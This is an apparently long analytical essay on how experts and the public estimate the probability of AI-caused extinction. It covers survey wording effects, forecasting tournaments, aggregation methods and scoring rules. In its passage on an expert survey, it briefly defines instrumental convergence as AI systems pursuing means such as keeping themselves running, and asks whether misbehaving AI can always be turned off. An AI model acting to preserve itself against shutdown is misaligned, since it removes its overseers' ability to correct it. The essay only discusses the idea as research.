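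If the same thing happens with AI, a researcher who means 1% and writes "very unlikely" will sound more worried than she is, and one who means 95% and writes "very likely" will sound less worried. One LessWrong reader defends asking for a p(doom) on similar grounds. He says many AI safety researchers are cheerful in person and, when asked how high the risk is, answer "high", as a climate scientist might about climate change. Some of them expect the listener's children to die, he says, but this becomes clear only when someone asks for a number.

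Budescu's survey also tested whether it helped to put the numerical range beside each phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Half the participants saw these ranges, and the other half had the IPCC's table of definitions. The estimates of those who saw the ranges matched the intended meanings better and were more similar across languages. This is good evidence for adding numbers to words, but the survey did not test giving numbers alone.

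People misread numbers as well. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who report the remark, would reserve that label for people whose p(doom) is about a thousand times lower. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague feelings, so both groups might as well skip the numbers. Although they strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, they prefer its bluntness. It calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and gives no probability.

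Khan's remark is a poor example for them, though, because it bewildered experts precisely because she had given the figure. If she had said only that she was an optimist, they would have assumed she thought the danger was remote, and nobody would have learned that she put it at about one in seven. The number conveyed her belief well enough, but no one could tell from it how much danger an optimist should be willing to accept.

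### What rounding loses

Even if everyone understood "unlikely" in the same way, the word would cover both a 20% chance and a 30% chance. That loses information only if forecasters can tell such chances apart, and many intelligence officials have doubted that they can. The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that it avoided precise numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

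Friedman and colleagues tested the doubt on data from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified superforecasters. Between 2011 and 2015, its volunteers gave percentages for questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The study used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a broader category and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. With two categories, for example, forecasts of 2% and 40% both turn into 25%.

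| Categories | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, untrained individuals | Average loss, superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two, as when analysts write "we judge that" | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |
| Three, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Seven official phrases of US intelligence (2015) | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |

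The percentages for superforecasters look absurd because their original errors were so small. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 and one of 25% scores 0.0625, about 156 times worse. A few such cases can dominate an average. On the median question, superforecasters' error rose by about 142% with two categories and 1.7% with the official phrases.

The study therefore makes a strong case against phrases like "we judge that", but a much weaker one against a good set of seven phrases, which preserved nearly all of an ordinary forecaster's accuracy. In practice the phrases would preserve less accuracy than the table suggests, because the calculation assumes a reader who knows the range each phrase covers and takes its midpoint. Kent's own board could not have done that. The ability to make fine distinctions also seems fairly common. Numeracy and education did not predict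 it once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill, while an hour of training in probability helped.

None of this shows that precision helps in forecasting extinction. The forecasts in the study were made an average of 76 days before their questions closed, and the researchers say they cannot draw conclusions from their data about forecasts several years ahead. They could also measure the value of precision only because they knew the outcomes. Rounding a p(doom) of 15% to "unlikely" loses information only if the 15% contained some, and nobody can check whether it did.

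The results for extreme probabilities are a further reason for caution. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which runs a project to forecast mass killings, that precision helped especially with very rare events. In the published results this holds for superforecasters, who lost 86% of their accuracy on average, and 32% at the median, when the researchers rounded their forecasts in the lowest and highest of seven equal categories. For forecasters as a whole, rounding these extreme forecasts reduced accuracy by 3.4% on average but slightly improved the median score. Under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more harshly, it improved the median by 7.5%. The lowest category, 0 to 14%, contains both Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% and many of the estimates that would make AI a top priority for governments. Much of the disagreement about extinction is therefore in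 the range where forecasters as a whole gained least from precision.

### Numbers that can contradict each other

When someone states a number and later revises it, others can see the change. An employee of Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, gives the example of a question the site published in December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% four days later, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Over the same weeks, commentators wrote that Russia probably would not attack, or flatly that it would not, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". It would have been hard to combine these phrases into an overall view. The percentages were easy to follow, though we can call their rise an improvement only because the invasion happened.

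She also describes how two people might react to the same news about AI. A sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and a worrier puts it at 10%. Then someone uses AI to shut down the American power grid for a day, which the sceptic had thought 1% likely and the worrier 80%. The sceptic's estimate rises to one in a thousand, while the worrier's rises only to 10.2%. The size of each change shows how much the attack surprised that person.

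These figures contain a mistake that supports her point better than the example does. Before the attack, the sceptic gave it a 1% chance of happening and would have put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand if it did. Multiplying the two gives a one in 100,000 chance of both, which is ten times the sceptic's estimate for catastrophe by any route, so the figures are incoherent. She calls the sceptic's change tenfold, so she probably meant the chance of catastrophe given an attack to be one in 100,000, which would be coherent. If the sceptic had only gone from "negligible" to "very small", nobody could have noticed the mistake.

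In his July 2008 post *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against making up probabilities without some decent basis for them. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. In his view, people learn nothing by turning a feeling into a percentage, and may end up believing that they reason more like Bayesians than they do. He also thought it more important for beliefs to be accurate than consistent with one another.

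In *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, Alexander (2013) defended invented numbers, such as figures that rated life in North Korea as 37% as good as life in the rich world. He found these figures interesting, though he did not think they were objectively correct. He recalls a class on Bayes' theorem in which the teacher supposed that a computer had a 5% chance of breaking each month. Even if the 5% is made up, it implies a 46% chance of breaking within a year, provided the risk is the same every month. A student who accepts the 5% but is almost certain the computer will last the year has made a mistake.

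A LessWrong commenter argued that people cannot multiply gut feelings, using the example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the world. Suppose you have a gut feeling about the chance that the safety studies missed something, and another about the chance that the collider would destroy the world if they had. The chance that it will destroy the world when switched on should equal the product of the two, but your gut feeling about that chance will probably be too high. If you put the first two chances at 10% and 1%, the product is 0.1%, which may be far lower than your feeling suggested.

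Converting a feeling into a percentage adds no evidence, as Yudkowsky argues, but Alexander is right that the percentage may then expose an error. To find the error, someone has to calculate with the number or compare it with others, which doesn't happen when a podcast guest says "20%" and moves on to the next question.

### Three rough answers

Some defenders claim much less for p(doom). *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a LessWrong post, defends it as a quick way to find out what to discuss. The writer would explain the basic arguments for concern to an employee of a leading AI company who gives less than 1%, but could go straight to what someone in that job ought to do if the employee gives 80%. A reader adds that there is a huge difference between less than 1%, 20% and more than 90%, and that one short question is an easy way to learn which of them a person believes. The writer admits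 that the number is not very useful between people who already know the arguments, and does not claim that their own figure of about 80% is well calibrated.

Liron Shapira of *Doom Debates* agrees that the difference between 30% and 70% is hardly worth arguing about. But he says more than a third of his guests do not accept that the figure lies between 10% and 90%. He thinks the question may yield only about one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer, but he considers that bit important. His example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. Tegmark's p(doom) was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%. Shapira found the debate much clearer once they had given these numbers, and he thinks the gap explains most of their disagreement about policy.

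The numbers showed that the two men disagreed about how likely the danger was, not just about the downsides of preventing it. It is less clear that this gap explains their politics, because a person who dislikes regulation for other reasons may find low estimates more convincing, and one who distrusts technology companies may find high ones more convincing. Asking each man whether AI will probably kill everyone would also have revealed their disagreement, but that question would not separate an estimate of 20% from one of 0.1%.

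People are also tempted to rank each other by their rough answers. The LessWrong post says that someone below 1% is probably unfamiliar with the arguments or "maybe dumb in some ways". Yet half of the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% or less, after months of argument. They may be wrong, but they had heard the arguments. It is better to ask people why their number is low, as the post recommends elsewhere, than to assume the reason.

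### The reduction in risk that a policy buys

People who refuse to state a probability still make decisions that imply something about what they believe. Suppose a government is considering a safety programme that costs $10 billion, and that it values preventing a global catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, or $125,000 for each of eight billion people. The programme is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 100,000, which is $10 billion divided by $1,000 trillion. A minister who funds the programme or turns it down is implicitly judging whether the reduction is larger than that, even if the minister says that nobody can put a number on such things.

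The threshold applies to the reduction in risk, not to p(doom). Suppose Ana thinks catastrophe is 60% likely and that a proposed law would reduce that to 59.9%. Ben thinks it is 2% likely and that the law would reduce that to 1%. Ben has ten times as much reason to support the law, although Ana's p(doom) is 30 times his. Carla agrees with Ana about the 60% but thinks the law would make catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on AI development would. She should oppose it.

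People can have an excellent reason to act even when p(doom) is low. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers imagines that astronomers find a large asteroid on course for Earth and that we are certain to divert it. The probability of disaster is close to zero only because we will divert the asteroid, so it would be absurd to cite the low risk as a reason to cancel the mission. A p(doom) that takes into account people's efforts to prevent catastrophe, as Paul Christiano's does, can mislead in the same way.

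The risk that would exist without a policy limits how much the policy can be worth. If that risk is one in a million, the $10 billion programme is not worth its price even if it works perfectly. For someone who puts the risk anywhere between 5% and 50%, this limit is so far above the threshold that the exact figure hardly matters, and the useful question is how much the programme would reduce it. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that a few percentage points often make no difference to a decision, but argue that over many decisions they will sometimes be critical. This argument is more convincing for intelligence agencies, which make such judgements every day, than for governments facing a few large choices about AI.

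### Reasons that the public can assess

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a threshold calculation is the wrong way to make burdensome policy, because a government owes its citizens an explanation. You can ignore a stranger's odds on the Kentucky Derby, but citizens cannot opt out of a law. An official who acts on a forecast must therefore be able to give the reasons for it, which is possible only if the forecaster has explained them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Explanation matters most when a policy burdens some people much more than others, as restrictions on openly released AI models would burden the companies that depend on them.

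This is a good argument against laws that rest only on a survey average. It is a weaker argument against probabilities, since forecasters can publish their reasons along with the number, as Narayanan and Kapoor ask them to. Reasons alone would not settle how large a sacrifice is fair, because that depends partly on how likely the danger is. The democratic principle, applied strictly, would also rule out much ordinary government. Reasonable people disagreed about whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia, and Kent thought Moscow might not have decided yet, but American officials still had to decide whether to prepare for an attack.

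Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss can justify almost anything. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God however unlikely you think God's existence is, because the reward for believing is infinite. If extinction is infinitely bad because it prevents all future lives, then any probability above zero makes it everyone's top priority. The problem remains even if we count only people alive today. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that believed the 1% estimate might consider drastic steps such as stopping AI development, even though the estimate could easily be a hundred times too high.

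The warning about such large errors is sound, but the comparison with Pascal is less fair. People insure their houses against fires that are less than 1% likely in any year without making Pascal's mistake, which is to let an infinite reward outweigh any probability. People who avoid numbers can make that mistake too, by saying that we "can't rule out" extinction and must therefore do whatever it takes to prevent it. If someone states a probability, others can at least reply that it is too small to justify the policy.

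The Metaculus employee disputes the conclusion that these forecasts should not inform policy, and compares AI with nuclear war. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, has written that forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today is about as hard as forecasting an American presidential election using only results from before 1804, and that people should try anyway. Much of the value comes from asking how the probability would change if, say, Ukraine tried to retake Crimea. She likewise thinks AI forecasts help policymakers mainly by identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe, and that the exact distribution of p(doom) estimates matters less. Policymakers should decide how much risk is unacceptable and what would be most likely to avert disaster.

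This concedes more than it seems to, because Narayanan and Kapoor already support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. The two sides largely agree that governments should watch for early signs and pay less attention to a single figure for doom. But she also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on unstated estimates. She asks how much restrictions on AI development would increase the risk, and what range of estimates their preferred policies are meant to suit. A policy that makes sense for risks between 0.01% and 1% may be far too weak if the risk is 20%, so officials need at least a rough answer to her second question before they can follow the advice.

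## How much the answer depends on who is asked and how

Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction caused by AI before 2100, and a group of AI experts gave 3%. In larger surveys, AI researchers have given medians of 5% and 10% for extinction or an equally severe loss of human power. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Some of this variation comes from differences between the questions, but people who answer the same question also disagree enormously. Wording matters too. In one experiment, the public's median fell by a factor of 600,000 when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages and mentioned lightning.

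### A tournament designed to produce agreement

The 0.38% and the 3% come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological pathogens and other dangers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers planned to let the two groups talk and have teams compete for money, hoping that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce good shared predictions. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, says that participants deliberated in four stages, received background material that included earlier expert estimates, wrote out the reasons for their forecasts, and had a financial incentive to persuade each other.

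The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The argument for this method is that people will do best by working hard and answering honestly, provided that hard work brings them closer to the truth and that they have no better way to guess each other's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt both conditions. They see little evidence about AI that could bring anyone closer to the truth. The tournament's medians are also public now, so forecasters in a second tournament could aim for them, and greater agreement might only show that they had read about the first.

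*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports large disagreements and "minimal convergence" over the five months of the first tournament. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave answers so low that Narayanan and Kapoor could not tell them from zero on the organisers' graph.

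The median AI expert's estimate was thus about eight times the median superforecaster's. But among the experts, the 75th percentile estimate was 48 times the 25th, so knowing which group someone belongs to doesn't help much in guessing their estimate. Among the superforecasters who gave an answer above zero, the highest was 100 billion times the lowest. Only 29 AI experts answered the question, and their median could easily have been somewhat different with another 29.

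The groups disagreed even more about the near future. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. For 2050, the ratio was about 37. This pattern would fit a partial disagreement about how soon AI will become powerful, although ratios can also grow very large because the probabilities are small.

Some of the spread would remain even if every forecaster were careful. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives the example of terrorism, for which the data are unusually good. Researchers recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found a clear trend in how the frequency of attacks falls as the death toll rises. Extending that trend to the whole human race gives a three-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the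 data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation needs another seven. If the trend bent very slightly downwards, the answer would be at least a thousand times lower. Two careful people could therefore disagree by that much using the same data, and AI risk has no such trend to extrapolate from.

### The narrower event that seemed more likely

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the third round, which surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had recently published at six leading venues. Each participant received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause specified and in whether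 there was a time limit.

| Cause named in the question | Answers in 2023 | Mean in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Mean and median in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 15.7%, 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 20.5%, 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | Not asked |

If people lose control of advanced AI and a catastrophe follows, AI advances have caused it. They could also cause one in other ways, such as by helping someone design a weapon. So the event in the second row cannot be more likely than the event in the first, but the people who were asked about it gave higher answers. No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both questions. The difference is also unlikely to be an accident of who received which version. The gap between the two means is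 about 2.7 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys. The difference went in the same direction in 2022. A plausible explanation is that "inability to control" describes how the disaster begins, which makes it easier to imagine, whereas "AI advances" can also bring to mind benefits such as new medicines.

The choice of question affects people's answers, but less than the medians suggest. Depending on the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of people gave a probability of at least 10%. Because people answer in round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once that share passes half. A shift of about ten people in every hundred is therefore enough to double the median.

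The same researchers also answered a question about the long run. They had to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among several possible outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average they gave 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This is little more than half the 16.2% in the table, even though the question assumes that the machines exist and could cover other terrible outcomes as well. Having to give part of the 100% to good outcomes probably made people give less to the bad ones.

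Their predictions about dates are even less consistent. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap and say that such effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts.

AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median for the broad question about AI advances had doubled in a year to 10%. That doubling exaggerates the change in researchers' fears, because the median had again only just moved from one round number to the next. The mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and across all three versions of the question,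 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. This is consistent with the survey, because a researcher may put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more, day to day, about fake videos. But it means that people can cite real data to claim either that AI researchers fear extinction or that hardly any of them do.

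### Percentages and odds

The experiment with lightning was part of the Forecasting Research Institute's work on the tournament. When the institute asked 912 college graduates for percentages, their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, it first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X". The medians fell to one in 15 million for extinction from any cause and one in 30 million for AI. The two medians for AI differ by a factor of 600,000, so at least one of them is wrong by a factor of more than 700, whatever the true probability is.

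titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of people's guesses to stay near a number they have just seen. In one well-known experiment, people who had watched a roulette wheel stop at a high number gave higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Being killed by lightning may have anchored the graduates to tiny probabilities. The percentages may have been anchored too, since people seldom use a percentage below 1 in everyday life. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the results cannot show which of them mattered more.

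A guess about extinction can also be further off than most guesses. Someone who has no idea how many people live in Tanzania still knows that the number is between ten thousand and a billion, which limits the error to about five orders of magnitude. The probability of extinction has no comparable lower limit. But when people answer in percentages, they may feel that caution requires them to stay away from zero. titotal imagines asking a man called Ed for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

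The odds version's estimate of one in 30 million would make AI-caused extinction this century a hundred times less likely than the lightning death in the example. People who know little about AI have no more reason to be that sure of safety than Ed has to say 5%, so we shouldn't conclude that the odds version is more careful or that its answer is the public's real estimate.

If researchers answer like Ed, their 5% is worth very little. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they do not. She says a researcher who believes 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, so it is hard to see why anyone would write 5. And if people who answer 5% believe the chance is tiny, it is unclear how to interpret the many answers of 10% or 50%. To her knowledge, only one experiment has found the effect. If it were general, she would expect people to lower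 their estimates as they thought more about the subject and came across other rare events. But researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI give similar or slightly higher numbers.

Her first two arguments are good ones against the idea that researchers hold a tiny probability and report it badly. But some researchers may have had no probability in mind until they saw the question, and the percentage sign may have helped them produce one. The argument about people who have thought more is weaker, because those who find AI frightening are more likely to keep thinking about it. The direct test would be to give AI researchers the odds version of the question, with its examples. Grace and colleagues think quantitative training might protect researchers from such a large swing, which is reasonable but still a guess.

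### Who chooses to answer

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and only 10% did in 2024. Critics suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying participants $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

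AI Impacts also has better evidence against the concern that alarmed respondents skewed its results. Some participants said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people, which meant at most that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. These people are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey to spread alarm, yet their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

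This convincingly answers the charge that activists produced the result, but it raises a different doubt. If people who have barely considered a question give the same median as people who have studied it, the danger may be obvious enough for any AI researcher to see. It may also be that people write 5% when they think something is unlikely but do not want to rule it out. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the second is uncomfortably close to Ed's reasoning.

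Other kinds of non-response are harder to assess, and not all of them inflate the figure. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply and gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for this would raise the estimates a little. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. It is unclear whether including more of them would raise or lower the median.

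The people who do reply may differ in what they have read. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those contacted, most of whom had papers at a large machine learning conference. Field asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. Field also asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

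Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The data give this only weak support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so knowledge of the idea accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. And about a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme, who knew the terms and were worried, so they could have produced part of the correlation.

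Field also ran a more direct test, in which each participant read a short passage, either one of three warnings about dangerous technology or, for comparison, an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. Reading a few paragraphs is not the same as knowing the subject, but the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments.

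The survey measured agreement with statements instead of probabilities, and agreement can be ambiguous too. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% but often hears it put at 50% could consistently agree with both statements.

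Narayanan and Kapoor think that people's choice of profession also inflates the estimates of both AI researchers and forecasters. Many people go into AI because they believe it can change the world, which can easily lead them to believe that it could change the world terribly. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which many people are concerned about existential risk, so a high p(doom) may draw people into forecasting. The claim about forecasters fits the tournament results poorly, since the superforecasters were far less worried than the AI experts, though they might have been even less worried without the overlap.

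Selection can lower estimates too. A student who expects AI to kill everyone may decide not to help build it, and a researcher who comes to expect this may leave the field and stop publishing at the venues AI Impacts samples from. At the summit whose attendees gave a median of 25%, selection clearly raised the estimates, because people rarely devote their careers to preventing something they consider negligible. We can't infer from these selection effects whose estimate is right, just as cardiologists probably worry more about heart disease than other people do and may well be correct.

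### Turning many answers into one

The method of combining survey answers can matter more than the wording of the question. Suppose five experts put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 12.3%, but the median, or middle answer, is 1%.

Another method is the geometric mean of the odds. The five answers correspond to odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 199, 1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Multiplying them gives odds of 1 to about 177 million. The fifth root of that is 1 to about 45, which is a probability of 2.2%. The methods also react very differently when one expert changes their answer:

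| Method | Original answers | Lowest answer becomes one in a billion | Highest answer becomes 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 12.3% | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.2% | 0.14% | 3.4% |

The mean is the right choice for someone who believes that one of the five experts has the correct probability but has no idea which. Each answer then has a one-in-five chance of being correct, which gives an overall probability of 12.3%. But 10 of those 12.3 points come from the one expert who answered 50%. If she misread the question or wanted to shock people, the mean is nearly useless.

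The median protects against such a person, and it suits a reporter who wants to say what a typical expert thinks. But it can leave out too much for someone making a decision. If two of the five have seen something that the other three missed, the median won't reflect it.

The geometric mean of odds makes sense if the experts are all estimating the same thing and their errors are multiplicative, so that each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. This may be realistic for people who reach their estimates by multiplying uncertain probabilities for several steps. Another advantage is that if all five experts learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, which is not generally true of the mean. But very small answers can pull the result down sharply. A single answer of 0% makes the result 0% whatever the other experts think, and some of the tournament's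 superforecasters did answer 0%.

The median answer to AI Impacts' broad question in 2023 was 5%, and the mean was 16%. The mean is so much higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Either figure can truthfully be reported as the result, but readers need to know about that minority in both cases.

No method can correct an error that everyone shares. Averaging works well when people's mistakes are independent and cancel out, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to expect this for AI, where most forecasters may share the same biases. Experts also read each other's estimates. titotal describes how a prominent thinker might casually put the probability of some new danger at 5%. Colleagues might then settle near 5% out of deference, and newcomers might take it for the sensible middle view. If the first person had said 0.1%, people might have settled on that instead.

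An extreme case of this is *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers instead of to people. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgements. They probably reflect the models' training data, which include published polls of experts, and the choices developers made in aligning the models. Asking another thousand models would therefore add almost nothing to the evidence from those polls.

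### Noise, disagreement or no settled belief

One possible explanation for why the numbers vary so much is that people have a definite credence but report it imprecisely, as Paul Christiano warned that he might. These errors should largely cancel out in a big group, and some of the AI Impacts results are consistent with that. For the two extinction questions that researchers answered in both 2022 and 2023, the medians were identical and the means differed by about one percentage point or less. On the long-run question, however, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, perhaps because opinion really changed. Random errors cannot explain why a whole group's answers rise or fall when the wording changes.

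The tournament is better evidence of real disagreement. People with no firm opinion tend to drift towards the views of those around them, particularly if, as in the tournament, they spend months discussing the subject and can earn money by predicting what the others will say. Yet the participants mostly kept their original views. Some may just have been stubborn, but a later study traced many of the disagreements to broad differences in worldview. Comparing the participants' short-range forecasts has not shown which side to trust.

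The college graduates, by contrast, probably had no number in mind until the survey asked for one. They thought that extinction from AI was very unlikely, and both 2% and one in 30 million can express that thought. Calling either figure their p(doom) would therefore be misleading. Polls of the public can still show whether people are worried, but not how worried they are on a scale from 0 to 100.

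AI researchers probably fall somewhere between the graduates and the tournament's participants. Their average answer ranged from 9% to 19% depending on changes of wording that should have made little difference, or a difference in the other direction. This suggests that they have a rough belief, and that wording can raise or lower the answer they give by a factor of two. A rise from 5% to 10% between two surveys is therefore weak evidence that anyone has become more frightened. But wording of this kind can't explain a gap as wide as the one between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the summit's 25%. A survey could test how firm the researchers' beliefs are by asking the same people for a percentage one month and for odds the next, and then showing them both answers. If someone could say which answer they meant, and gave it again a few weeks later, their credence would be worth recording.

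## Whether anyone's skill at estimating extinction risk can be checked

Someone whose p(doom) stays the same from month to month may still be badly wrong. We decide whether to trust a weather forecaster by looking at her record, and we could try the same with AI by finding people who have forecast well and asking them about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this cannot work. One of their arguments is mathematical and proves much less than they claim, but the others are harder to answer.

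### Scoring forecasts

Suppose Maya gives a 10% chance that a certain president will lose office this year. Her Brier score is the squared gap between her forecast and the outcome, so it will be 0.1² = 0.01 if the president stays in office and 0.9² = 0.81 if not. Her logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so it will be −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105 if the president stays in office and −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.303 if not. Lower is better under both rules.

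The logarithmic score is proper, like the Brier score. If the true chance is 10%, saying 1% would worsen Maya's expected score from 0.325 to 0.470. But the two rules treat extreme forecasts very differently:

| Forecast | Brier, event does not happen | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
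| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.210 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

When an unlikely event happens, the Brier score penalizes a forecaster who said 0.01% only slightly more than one who said 1%, while the logarithmic score penalizes her twice as much. If she said 0%, her logarithmic penalty is infinite, and no other forecasts can offset it.

Maya may have been lucky with one president, so a useful record needs many forecasts. According to *Research Summary Prediction Polling*, the Good Judgment Project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts across 200 questions. That is weaker evidence of skill if most of the answers were "no", since always forecasting "no" would also do well. Stronger evidence comes from comparing forecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best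 human forecasters*, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

Forecasts can have a good record overall and still be wrong on particular subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low.

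### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor think that one such error, exaggerating very small risks, is impossible to detect. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know all of them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is therefore the better forecaster, but we would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of seeing this in their average logarithmic scores, and about a trillion to see it in their average Brier scores.

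G's floor, ε, is 0.01. F and G give different forecasts only when the true probability p is below ε, which is the case for a fraction ε of the questions. On each of these questions, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (ε − p)². The difference averages ε²/3 over these questions and ε³/3, or about 0.0000003, over all questions. With the logarithmic score, the average difference is about ε/4 over these questions and about ε²/4, or 0.000025, over all questions.

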